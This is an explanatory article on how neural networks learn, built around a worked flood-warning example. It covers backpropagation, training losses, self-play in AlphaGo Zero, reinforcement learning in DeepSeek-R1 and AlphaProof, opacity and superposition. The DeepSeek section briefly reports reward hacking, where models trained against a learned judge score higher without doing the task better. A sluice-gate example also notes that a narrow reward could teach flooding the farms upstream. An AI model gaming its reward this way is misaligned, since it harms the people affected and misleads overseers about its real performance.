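# How neural networks learn, and when advice that people cannot explain can be trusted

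## What a neural network is and what it takes from the brain

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next, and the program's behaviour comes from these weights rather than from rules that people wrote. Engineers set the weights by training the network, which means running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that its answers improve on some measure. Suppose such a network advises the authorities to evacuate a town before a flood. Its advice has usually been right, but nobody can say why it gives that advice today, not even the engineers who built it, although they can print out every number in it. Should the authorities order people out of their homes?

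Arguments about such a case tend to confuse correctness, reliability, explanation and justified trust. A single answer is correct if it matches the facts. A system is reliable if it is correct at a known, high rate on a stated kind of case, such as predicting floods on one river a day ahead. An answer is explained when someone can give the reasons that produced it, in a form that another person can follow and dispute. Trust in an answer is justified when whoever relies on it has good grounds for doing so, given what is at stake.

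Each of these can occur without the others. A coin that lands on "evacuate" the night before a flood has given a correct answer, but it is not reliable. A system that is right 95 times in 100 is reliable and still wrong five times. A hydrologist can explain a forecast clearly and be wrong because the gauge she read had jammed. A system may also be very reliable without anyone having checked, but then the people who trust it are lucky and their trust is unjustified. Hurricane forecasters, who already use neural networks, can at least score them against every storm. The evacuation is hard because there is no explanation and somebody has to decide whether the system is reliable enough without one.

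### One unit, then a small network

The artificial unit is a short sum followed by one more operation. With two inputs it is

y = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + b)

The inputs are x1 and x2, and w1 and w2 are their weights. A larger input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias, b, shifts the total up or down and so sets how much input it takes for the unit to respond. The activation function, f, then transforms the total. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so it suits an answer that people want to read as a probability.

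Engineers arrange units in layers. The inputs form the first layer and the output forms the last. The layers in between are called "hidden" because their values are neither the input data nor the final answer. In the simplest design, each unit takes its inputs from the layer before it, so the calculation runs in one direction from the first layer to the last.

A flood-warning network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to calculate by hand. The inputs are rainfall and river level, each scaled from 0 to 1. On the example day, rainfall is x1 = 0.8 and river level is x2 = 0.5.

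- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) = max(0, 0.3) = 0.3
- h2 = max(0, −x1 + x2 + 0.5) = max(0, 0.2) = 0.2
- score = 2h1 − h2 − 0.2 = 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2
- flood probability = 1/(1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.55

Nine numbers define this whole calculation: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and a bias at the output. Networks in practical use do the same thing with millions or billions of weights.

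The sigmoid guarantees only that the output lies between 0 and 1. An output of 0.55 can be called a probability if floods follow on about 55 of every 100 days that get this output, a property forecasters call calibration. A single flood or dry night cannot show whether the figure is right. To turn 0.55 into advice, somebody has to choose the probability at which the town should evacuate. That choice depends on the consequences of leaving and of staying, which are not among the nine numbers.

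Without the max(0, z) step, the hidden layer would add nothing. Multiplying out the brackets would reduce the score to 3x1 + x2 − 2.7, which a single unit could compute. More layers would not help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With the step, a hidden unit can drop to zero, so the network in effect uses different formulas for different kinds of day.

| Rainfall | River level | h1 | h2 | Score | Flood probability |
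|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.7 | 0.15 |

The last row is absurd. It gives a river at the top of its scale under a clear sky a lower flood probability than an empty river, though melting snow or a release from a dam could easily produce that reading. The weights were chosen to keep the arithmetic short rather than learned from data, so the error is no surprise. When h1 is zero, the score for these readings reduces to x1 − x2 − 0.7, so a higher river lowers the score. Anyone who can do school algebra can find this fault in a minute, before it does any harm. A network with a billion weights is opaque, meaning that engineers can record every step of its arithmetic but people cannot follow those steps to the reasons for its output.

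### What came from neuroscience

The unit began as a theory of nerve cells. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated its firing as a proposition that is either true or false. They assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions through which other cells act on it, are active within a very short time. In the notation above, such a cell is a unit whose weights all equal 1 and whose f jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. They also assumed that any active inhibitory synapse vetoes the firing. The paper also considers a milder inhibition, an early form of the negative weight, which raises the threshold by one, much as a weight of −1 would. It proves that a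 net with vetoes can do whatever a net with this milder inhibition can do, apart from differences in timing.

Their main result was that logical expressions can describe the behaviour of every such net, and that for any expression meeting certain conditions one can construct a net that behaves accordingly. They illustrated this with an illusion in which a cold object produces a feeling of heat if it touches the skin only for a moment, but only cold if it stays. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one time step earlier. It also fires if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier, so a brief chill registers as heat. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

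That net does not learn, because one of the five assumptions is that its structure does not change with time. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning permanently alters real nervous systems, and they handled this by substituting a fictitious fixed net that would give the same behaviour. In this founding paper of the field, they already distinguished behaving like a brain from working like one, writing that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

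The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning to neural networks. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" in which a grid of light-sensitive points feeds a set of association units through largely random connections. An association unit fires when its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory ones reach a threshold. The association units drive response units, which compete until one suppresses the rest. Each association unit has a "value", the strength of all its outputs. Units that are active during reinforcement gain value, so the same picture is more likely to bring the same response next time. In one of the three versions Rosenblatt analysed, the active units gain value at the expense of the inactive ones and the total stays constant. Present-day networks instead give every connection its own weight.

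Rosenblatt also took a side in a dispute about memory that bears on the evacuation. Some theorists of his day held that the brain stores coded images, so that someone with the wiring diagram and the code could in principle reconstruct what an organism remembers, much as one develops a photographic negative. Rosenblatt sided with those who thought the nervous system stores no images, only new connections that make some responses more likely than others, so there is no code from which to reconstruct a memory. Whether or not this is true of brains, it describes a trained network fairly well. Training changes the network's weights but leaves no list of reasons, so having all the weights does not by itself let an engineer explain what the network does.

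He deliberately kept his distance from biology because he wanted to show general properties of intelligent systems without getting stuck in the often unknown details of particular organisms. The press was less careful, and on 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" about a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

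### Where the likeness ends

A living nerve cell sends spikes, brief pulses whose timing can matter. The unit in the toy network outputs a single number, such as 0.3, which can represent a firing rate but not the timing of individual spikes. AZoLifeSciences' *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (2026) reports a study in Science suggesting that dendrites, the branches that receive most of a cell's input, compute independently of the cell body. If so, a fair model of one cell would need several units. The brain also uses less power. It runs on roughly 20 watts, while a single processor of the kind that trains large networks can draw several hundred.

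The longest-running dispute is about learning. When a system with many connections gives a bad answer, the problem of working out which connections to change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks mostly solve it by backpropagation, which works from the output back towards the inputs to calculate a separate correction for each weight. Suppose the toy network's town did flood, so the score should have been higher. Then h1 should have been larger and h2 smaller, because the output unit gives h1 a weight of 2 and h2 a weight of −1. Working out these opposite corrections requires knowing the exact weights closer to the output.

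A synapse in a living brain has no obvious way to get that knowledge. As far as anyone knows, it changes in response to what reaches it locally, including chemicals such as dopamine that spread to large groups of cells at once. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the objection to Francis Crick and adds some practical ones. The backward calculation cannot begin until the forward one has finished, and the system has to store every unit's activity in the meantime.

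*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way round the difficulty. Feedback connections are everywhere in the cortex, but it is hard to see how they could carry the error signals that strict backpropagation requires. They might instead alter the activity of the cells they reach, and differences in that activity would give each synapse a local approximation of the error signal. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a model of cortical circuits in which some populations of cells represent the world and others represent errors. The model carries out backpropagation, which shows how a cortex might do so but not that a real one does. Other researchers doubt that backpropagation is the right thing to look for. In the scheme proposed in *Inferring neural activity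 before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024), the network first settles into the activity that learning ought to produce, and the weights then change to preserve it.

Direct evidence was scarce because experimenters did not know what any given neuron contributed to a task, so they could not say what correction it should receive. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they set the contributions themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and linked their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, more in the other turned it away, and reaching the target earned a reward. The mice learned the task, within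 a week according to MIT when the final paper appeared in Nature in February 2026.

The team compared the signal in each neuron's outer dendrites with the signal near its cell body. In all six mice, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the unhelpful one while the error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed while the error grew. h1 and h2 would need the same arrangement, in which units with opposite effects receive opposite signals. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that damp the dendrites, the error signals vanished and learning broke down.

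This is good evidence that the cortex can send individual neurons signals suited to their roles, which many neuroscientists had doubted, but it is weaker evidence for backpropagation. The signals followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. They were also faint. A classifier using the dendritic signals could tell trials heading for success from trials heading for failure 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The inhibitory cells also made the neurons less active in general, which may be why learning failed. Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals guide changes in synapses rather than serve the neurons' current computation. Surveys are also cautious. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible", and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds no biologically plausible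 substitute that yet matches its scale and generality.

### Whether the likeness matters for trust

This dispute does not bear on the evacuation. Brains learn from experience and cope with new situations, which is a weak reason to expect that a machine that learns as they do can learn something. It is no reason to believe what a particular network outputs about a particular river. Brains are often wrong, sometimes because of the way they are wired, as with the cold object that feels hot. McCulloch and Pitts's net reproduces that mistake, which makes it a better likeness of the nervous system.

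People sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss a network's advice as mere arithmetic, nothing like thought. A pocket calculator also does mere arithmetic, and its users are right to rely on it. Proof that the cortex runs backpropagation would not change the toy network's output, which would still be a flood probability of 0.15 for a brimming river under a clear sky.

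## How a network learns from data and from its own trials

A person picked the flood network's nine numbers by hand. Training replaces such numbers with ones that fit the records of what the river did. To train a network, engineers need a measure of how bad each answer was and a procedure that changes the weights to lower that measure.

### The loss, and one step to reduce it

Engineers call the measure the loss. When a network outputs a probability, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. On the example day the network put the chance of a flood at 0.55, and the town flooded, so the loss is

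−ln 0.55 = 0.60

The loss for a dry night would have been −ln 0.45 = 0.80, because the network gave that outcome a probability of 0.45. Confident mistakes have much larger losses. For example, an output of 0.01 before a flood gives a loss of 4.6.

Each of the nine numbers should move in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction depends on a slope, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in the number. For the score, the slope is the output minus the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and a dry night as 0. Here it is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, and the minus sign means that a higher score would have lowered the loss. This slope is the error signal at the output, and backpropagation carries it back through the network one layer at a time.

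- The slope for a weight into the output unit is the error signal times the value that the weight multiplies. For h1, which was 0.3, that gives −0.45 × 0.3 ≈ −0.14.
- The error signal at a hidden unit is the output's signal times the weight between them. It is −0.45 × 2 = −0.90 at h1 and −0.45 × −1 = 0.45 at h2. Both units were above zero that day. A unit that max(0, z) had set to zero would receive no signal and would not change.
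- The slope for a weight into a hidden unit is that unit's signal times the input. For rainfall into h1 it is −0.90 × 0.8 = −0.72.
- A bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1, so its slope equals its unit's signal.

The nine slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every number a little way against its slope:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.1, the whole step looks like this.

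| Number | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, rainfall to h1 | 1 | −0.72 | 1.072 |
| Weight, river to h1 | 1 | −0.45 | 1.045 |
| Bias of h1 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.910 |
| Weight, rainfall to h2 | −1 | 0.36 | −1.036 |
| Weight, river to h2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.977 |
| Bias of h2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.455 |
| Weight, h1 to score | 2 | −0.14 | 2.014 |
| Weight, h2 to score | −1 | −0.09 | −0.991 |
| Bias of the score | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.155 |

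Running the same day through the new numbers gives h1 = 0.47 and h2 = 0.11. The score rises from 0.2 to 0.68, which raises the flood probability from 0.55 to 0.66 and lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.41.

Anyone can check a slope by changing one weight slightly and running the network again. When the weight from rainfall to h1 rises from 1 to 1.01, the loss falls by about 0.007, which matches the slope of −0.72. Finding every slope this way would take a separate run for each weight, or a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation finds them all with one forward pass and one backward pass, which makes it practical to train large networks.

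The step also changed the network's answers for other days. The answer for a brimming river under a clear sky rose from 0.15 to 0.21, which was an improvement, but the answer for an empty river on a dry day also rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35, when it should have fallen. A learning rate of 1 would have pushed the example day to 0.99 and the empty river to 0.55, so a single flood would have made the network predict floods even on dry days with an empty river. Engineers therefore take small steps and usually average the slopes over many examples before each step.

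Averaging also shows why this loss suits forecasting. Suppose the training records contain 100 days on which the network outputs 0.55, and floods followed on 55 of them. Each flood day sends back −0.45 and each dry day sends back 0.55. Since 55 × −0.45 and 45 × 0.55 cancel, the days together leave the output unchanged. If there had been 70 floods, the total would have been negative and the output would have risen. Training with this loss therefore tends towards calibration, at least on the days in the records.

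Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the procedure widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, using squared error as the loss instead of the logarithm. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently. Their networks started from small random weights, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. In a perceptron, the connections into the hidden units are fixed beforehand, so training can only change how the machine uses features it already has. Backpropagation improved on this by training those connections too, so the network forms its own features.

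One of their examples was a network that had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence about this. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network had solved the problem with two hidden units. In each unit, mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row added up to zero. The sizes of the three weights on either side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other row added up to zero. The network learned this rule without anyone writing it, and it has so few weights that a person can still read the rule from them.

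Gradient descent may not find the best possible weights. It reduces the error from wherever it starts and may stop at a low point that is not the lowest one. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely did much harm in practice, and that adding a few connections usually let the network avoid the problem.

### Why memorising is not learning

A network with enough weights can nearly memorise its training records, like a file that lists every past day with its outcome. Such a file would have zero loss on those days but could not forecast tomorrow. When a network fits accidents in its training records, such as a flood that happened to fall on a Tuesday, its loss on those records can keep falling while its forecasts get worse, which is called overfitting. Engineers cannot detect this from the training loss, so they set some of the data aside, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the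 part they set aside. A network that does well on these held-out cases is said to generalise.

Rumelhart and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the right relatives. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees for 1,500 sweeps through them, and then answered the other four correctly.

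The weights show how it managed this. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about nationality or age. After training, one hidden unit mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Most units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced nearly the same values inside the network. Facts about one family therefore helped it answer questions about the other, which a memorised list could not do. But four questions is a very small test, and a network that was right about half of such facts would answer all four correctly one time in sixteen.

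How engineers divide the data matters as much as how much they hold back. Days within a single storm resemble each other, so a network trained on Tuesday and Thursday and tested on Wednesday is tested on data much like what it has already seen. For a river, it is better to hold out whole years. Engineers also use held-out results to choose between designs or decide when to stop training, and each choice fits the system slightly to those cases. The final test therefore needs data that nobody has looked at. Even then, it only shows how well the network works in conditions like those in the records. It will not reveal a shortcut, which is a pattern that holds throughout the records but fails where the town wants to use the network.

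### Predicting hidden parts of raw data

River gauges supply the outcomes that the flood network needs. For many other tasks, people have to supply them by labelling thousands of scans or transcribing hours of speech, which is slow and expensive. "Self-learning" is a loose name for several ways of avoiding that work. Depending on the method, the training signal comes from human writing, a rule-based check or the system's own games, and the source matters to anyone relying on the result.

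The cheapest signal comes from hiding part of some raw data and training a network to predict it. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Take the words "The river burst its". The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text itself supplies the answer, "banks". If the network gave "banks" 0.80, the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22, and if it gave 0.05 the loss is 3.0. For a whole passage the losses add up:

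loss = −Σ ln P(token t, given all earlier tokens)

This is the flood network's loss with more than two possible outcomes. The error signal also has the same form. For "banks" it is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, and for each wrong token it is the probability the network gave that token. Backpropagation then uses these errors to compute the gradient for each weight.

Because any text can be used for training, the amount of data can be enormous. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the base model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and biases and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still learns by prediction and keeps a component from V3 that predicts several tokens ahead.

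No one labelled those pages, but people wrote most of them, and the loss measures how well the network predicts what people write. If many websites repeat that a town has never flooded, predicting that sentence lowers the loss whether or not it is true. The network also learns much that is true, because facts often help in predicting the next word, but the training signal alone does not separate true statements from false ones.

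### Trial and error against a reward

Some tasks have no known correct answer for a network to predict. Suppose a network controls a sluice gate above the town and outputs the probability of opening it. One evening the output is 0.55, the gate opens, and the season ends with less damage than usual. Nobody can say whether opening the gate was the best choice that evening. The engineers have only the reward, a number that came out above average.

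Reinforcement learning is training on such numbers. One standard method treats the action taken as if it had been the right answer, then multiplies the correction by the reward minus the average reward. If the reward was one unit above average, the error signal is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, as on the night of the flood, and opening becomes more likely on similar evenings. If the reward was one unit below average, the sign flips and opening becomes less likely, and if the reward was average, nothing changes.

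A single good season may be luck, so the method needs a great many trials, including bad ones. A real river floods only a few times a decade, and each experiment could destroy people's homes. Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes where trials can be repeated many times with little harm and the results are easy to check. A simulated river would meet both conditions, but the network would learn to manage the simulation, and its skill on the real river would depend on how closely the two agree.

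The reward also has to measure what people want. A reward that counted only damage in the town could teach the network to flood the farms upstream.

### Self-play

In a board game, a program can generate its own trials by playing both sides. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained its Go program AlphaGo to imitate human experts, and a version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The program started with random weights and the rules, and improved by repeating a loop.

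1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move, together with a value v, its estimate of whether the player to move will win.
2. A search explores what might follow. It runs 1,600 simulations from the position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good values so far, and moves with a high p that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value enters the averages for the moves leading there. The share of visits that each move ends up with gives a second set of probabilities, π.
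3. The program picks its move according to π, for Black and White alike, until the game is over. The rules decide the winner, and z records the result for the player to move as +1 or −1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights on positions sampled from recent games. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose there are three possible moves, the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search split its visits 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's value was 0.2 and the player went on to win, so the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training will raise v. The second term multiplies each logarithm by the search's share and adds them up:

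−(0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.70 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.2) = 1.10

The second term is the same loss the flood network used, with the search's shares in place of a single known outcome. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network proposed the same shares as the search, so training moves the network's first guess towards the result of looking ahead. In the third term, θ stands for all the weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. This term adds a small penalty for large weights, scaled by c, which discourages overfitting.

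Two things prevent a Go program that learns only from its own games from reinforcing its mistakes. First, the rules determine the winner, not the network, so game results eventually contradict the network's wrong values. Second, the network nearly always plays better with search than on its own. In the longest run of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Each round of training transfers some of that advantage to the network, which makes the next search stronger.

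The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It predicted them better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was much better at Go and beat it within the first day of training. Training had brought each network closer to the goal its loss measured, which was imitation for one and winning for the other.

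The self-taught player learned in a different order from people. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variants that nobody had known. It did not master "ladders" until late in training, though beginners learn these long chains of captures early.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, uses the same loss, with z = 0 for a draw. In chess it overtook Stockfish, the leading program of the time, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised processors generated games. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. During play AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million,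 using its network to select the few worth examining. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Self-play also requires complete rules that a computer can apply millions of times, and an indisputable result at the end. No such rules exist for how a river behaves or for a town's decision to evacuate.

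### Language models that learn from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can often check the result, either by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. Engineers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started with a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained only to predict text, and trained it further on problems with checkable answers. This further training, which produced their first model, R1-Zero, included no worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a simple format, with the reasoning before the answer.

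The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one step may shift the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

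R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same period, its written reasoning grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, which no one had programmed or demonstrated during this training.

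How much of this the model taught itself is debatable. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked chains of reasoning, and that this is why the model could produce plausible attempts. A network with random weights would have failed every problem and received no signal to learn from. The reinforcement learning is more fairly described as selecting and strengthening methods that the model could already produce occasionally, though it did make the model more accurate.

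*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a further weakness of the reward, which is that it shows only whether an attempt succeeded, not where it went wrong. An attempt that contains a mistake but still reaches the right number earns full reward, so the mistake is rewarded too. The check is therefore much less precise than backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for every weight, but only after the attempt has been scored.

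DeepSeek used fixed rules for these rewards instead of a second network trained to judge the answers, because models trained for long against such a network learn to score higher without doing the task better, a failure known as reward hacking. For ordinary conversation, where no rule can grade an answer, DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with learned judges and human-written examples. It used the judge of human preferences only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* makes the same distinction between mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and chatbot prose, where quality is a matter of taste.

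By August 2026, training on verifiable rewards had become a standard part of building language models, according to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026). A model can still overfit when the checker is sound. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training a model to write programs with proofs of correctness, using a verifier to score each attempt. The average reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581 after 430 steps. Later, the reward on training problems kept rising while held-out results fell behind. The verifier applied the same standard to every attempt, but the model was increasingly learning the specifics of its training problems.

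DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest relative of AlphaZero in mathematics and combines most of the methods above. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. In the main phase, the network tried to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, guided by a search as in Go. The statements were in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of a proof, so a flawed argument received no reward even if its conclusion was right. For testing, the team held out problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates set in even-numbered years since 1990.

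At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. Two later systems listed in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

### Whether a self-learning system changes while people use it

Despite the name, a "self-learning" machine's weights usually stay fixed while people depend on it. AlphaZero's weights changed continually during training, but the matches against Stockfish used fully trained copies. During a match, AlphaZero runs a new search at every move, so it can respond to its opponent without changing its weights.

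The same holds for most chatbots. DeepSeek published R1's weights as files that anyone can download, and answering a question does not alter them. A chatbot can use something the user told it ten minutes ago because the earlier conversation is part of its input. Services that appear to remember a user from one week to the next mostly store notes and add them to the input later. What people type can still affect a future model if the company collects it and trains on it. This retraining produces new weights, and the company decides when to release them. Some of the questions used to build R1's judge of helpfulness came from users who had agreed to have their text used for training.

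Other systems need frequent retraining because the conditions they deal with keep changing. Spammers adopt new tricks and shops add new products, so operators retrain spam filters and shop recommendation systems on recent data, in some cases many times a day. A network that predicts floods might need retraining after engineers build a dam or a wildfire strips the hillsides, because the river would then respond differently to the same rain.

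AlphaProof is an exception. When an ordinary search fails on a hard problem, it can generate many variants of that problem, train on them, and return to the original with altered weights. On two sets of held-out problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one processor. Changing the weights does not put the proofs in doubt, because Lean still checks each one just as strictly.

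Flood advice has no such checker, so it matters in practice whether the network's weights stay fixed. If they do, the town can build a single record of forecasts and outcomes over many seasons. But if the operators retrain the network every spring, last year's record describes a different network from the one advising evacuation in the autumn. Even one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changed the toy network's answer for every day in its table, so the operators would have to test the new version on held-out floods before the town relied on it.

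## Why the answer can be right when nobody can see the reason

Suppose the operators retrain the flood network, test it on floods that were not in its training data, and find that it forecasts most of them correctly. Its weights must contain some good rule, since the same readings always give the same output and the output is usually right. But the operators still cannot say what the rule is. Some possible causes of this are easy to fix, but others may be impossible to fix.

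### Secrecy and complexity

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) review what makes people call a system a black box. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, the user may lack the training to follow them, or the workings may be too complex for anyone to follow. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner does not publish the formula, although the documentation suggests that it is simple enough for people to follow. DeepSeek's R1 is the opposite case, since anyone can download all its weights but nobody can find a rule by reading them.

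A court can order a company to disclose a formula, and an official who cannot follow it can hire someone who can, but neither step helps when a network is too complex for anyone to understand. If the town forced its contractor to hand over a flood-forecasting network with a billion weights, it would get a file of a billion numbers. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to trace one forecast from the gauges to the output, and might still not know why the network produced it.

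Complexity can hide how training produced the weights, and it can hide what rule the weights now carry out. Philosophers treat these as separate kinds of opacity because knowing about one does not tell you about the other. An engineer could log every correction that gradient descent makes to a large network and still not know what the finished network responds to in the readings. Anyone can read the rule in Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry detector from its final weights without knowing what happened in any of the 1,425 sweeps that produced them. The authorities deciding on an evacuation mainly need to know what the network has learned, because a history of its training would not tell them what in today's readings led to the advice.

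### How one unit comes to serve many features

Looking at units one at a time usually fails to show what a large network has learned, though it worked for the family-tree network, in which one hidden unit mostly separated the English from the Italians. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or snowmelt in a set of river readings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that single units in language models seldom correspond to one clean feature. Many units respond to several unrelated features.

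Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. They demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw, including one that had to pass five features through two hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own direction. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

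A flood network might store five facts in two units in the same way. Each row of the table gives the two units' values when only one fact is present.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snowmelt | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dam release | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| High tide | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Blocked culvert | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Saturated soil | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two values by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. On a day with only snowmelt, the units hold 1 and 0. The test for snowmelt gives 1.00, the tests for a dam release and saturated soil give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying max(0, z) leaves 0.69 for snowmelt and zero for the other four features, which is correct.

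The scheme fails when features coincide. On a day with both snowmelt and a high tide, the units hold 0.19 and 0.59. The test for a dam release gives 0.62, while the tests for snowmelt and high tide give only 0.19 each. After the bias and max(0, z) are applied, the output shows only a dam release, which has not happened. This error is tolerable in training if it is rare. If each feature occurs independently on one day in ten, two or more coincide on 8% of days. If each occurred on half of all days, two or more would coincide on 81% of days, and the network would perform better if it kept only two features.

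An engineer who inspected only unit 1 would learn little, because it responds to all five features. A value of 0.31 could mean either a dam release or saturated soil. Snowmelt is the only feature represented by a single unit, but that is unit 1, which also responds to the other four. Disabling unit 1 to see what it does would disturb every feature at once.

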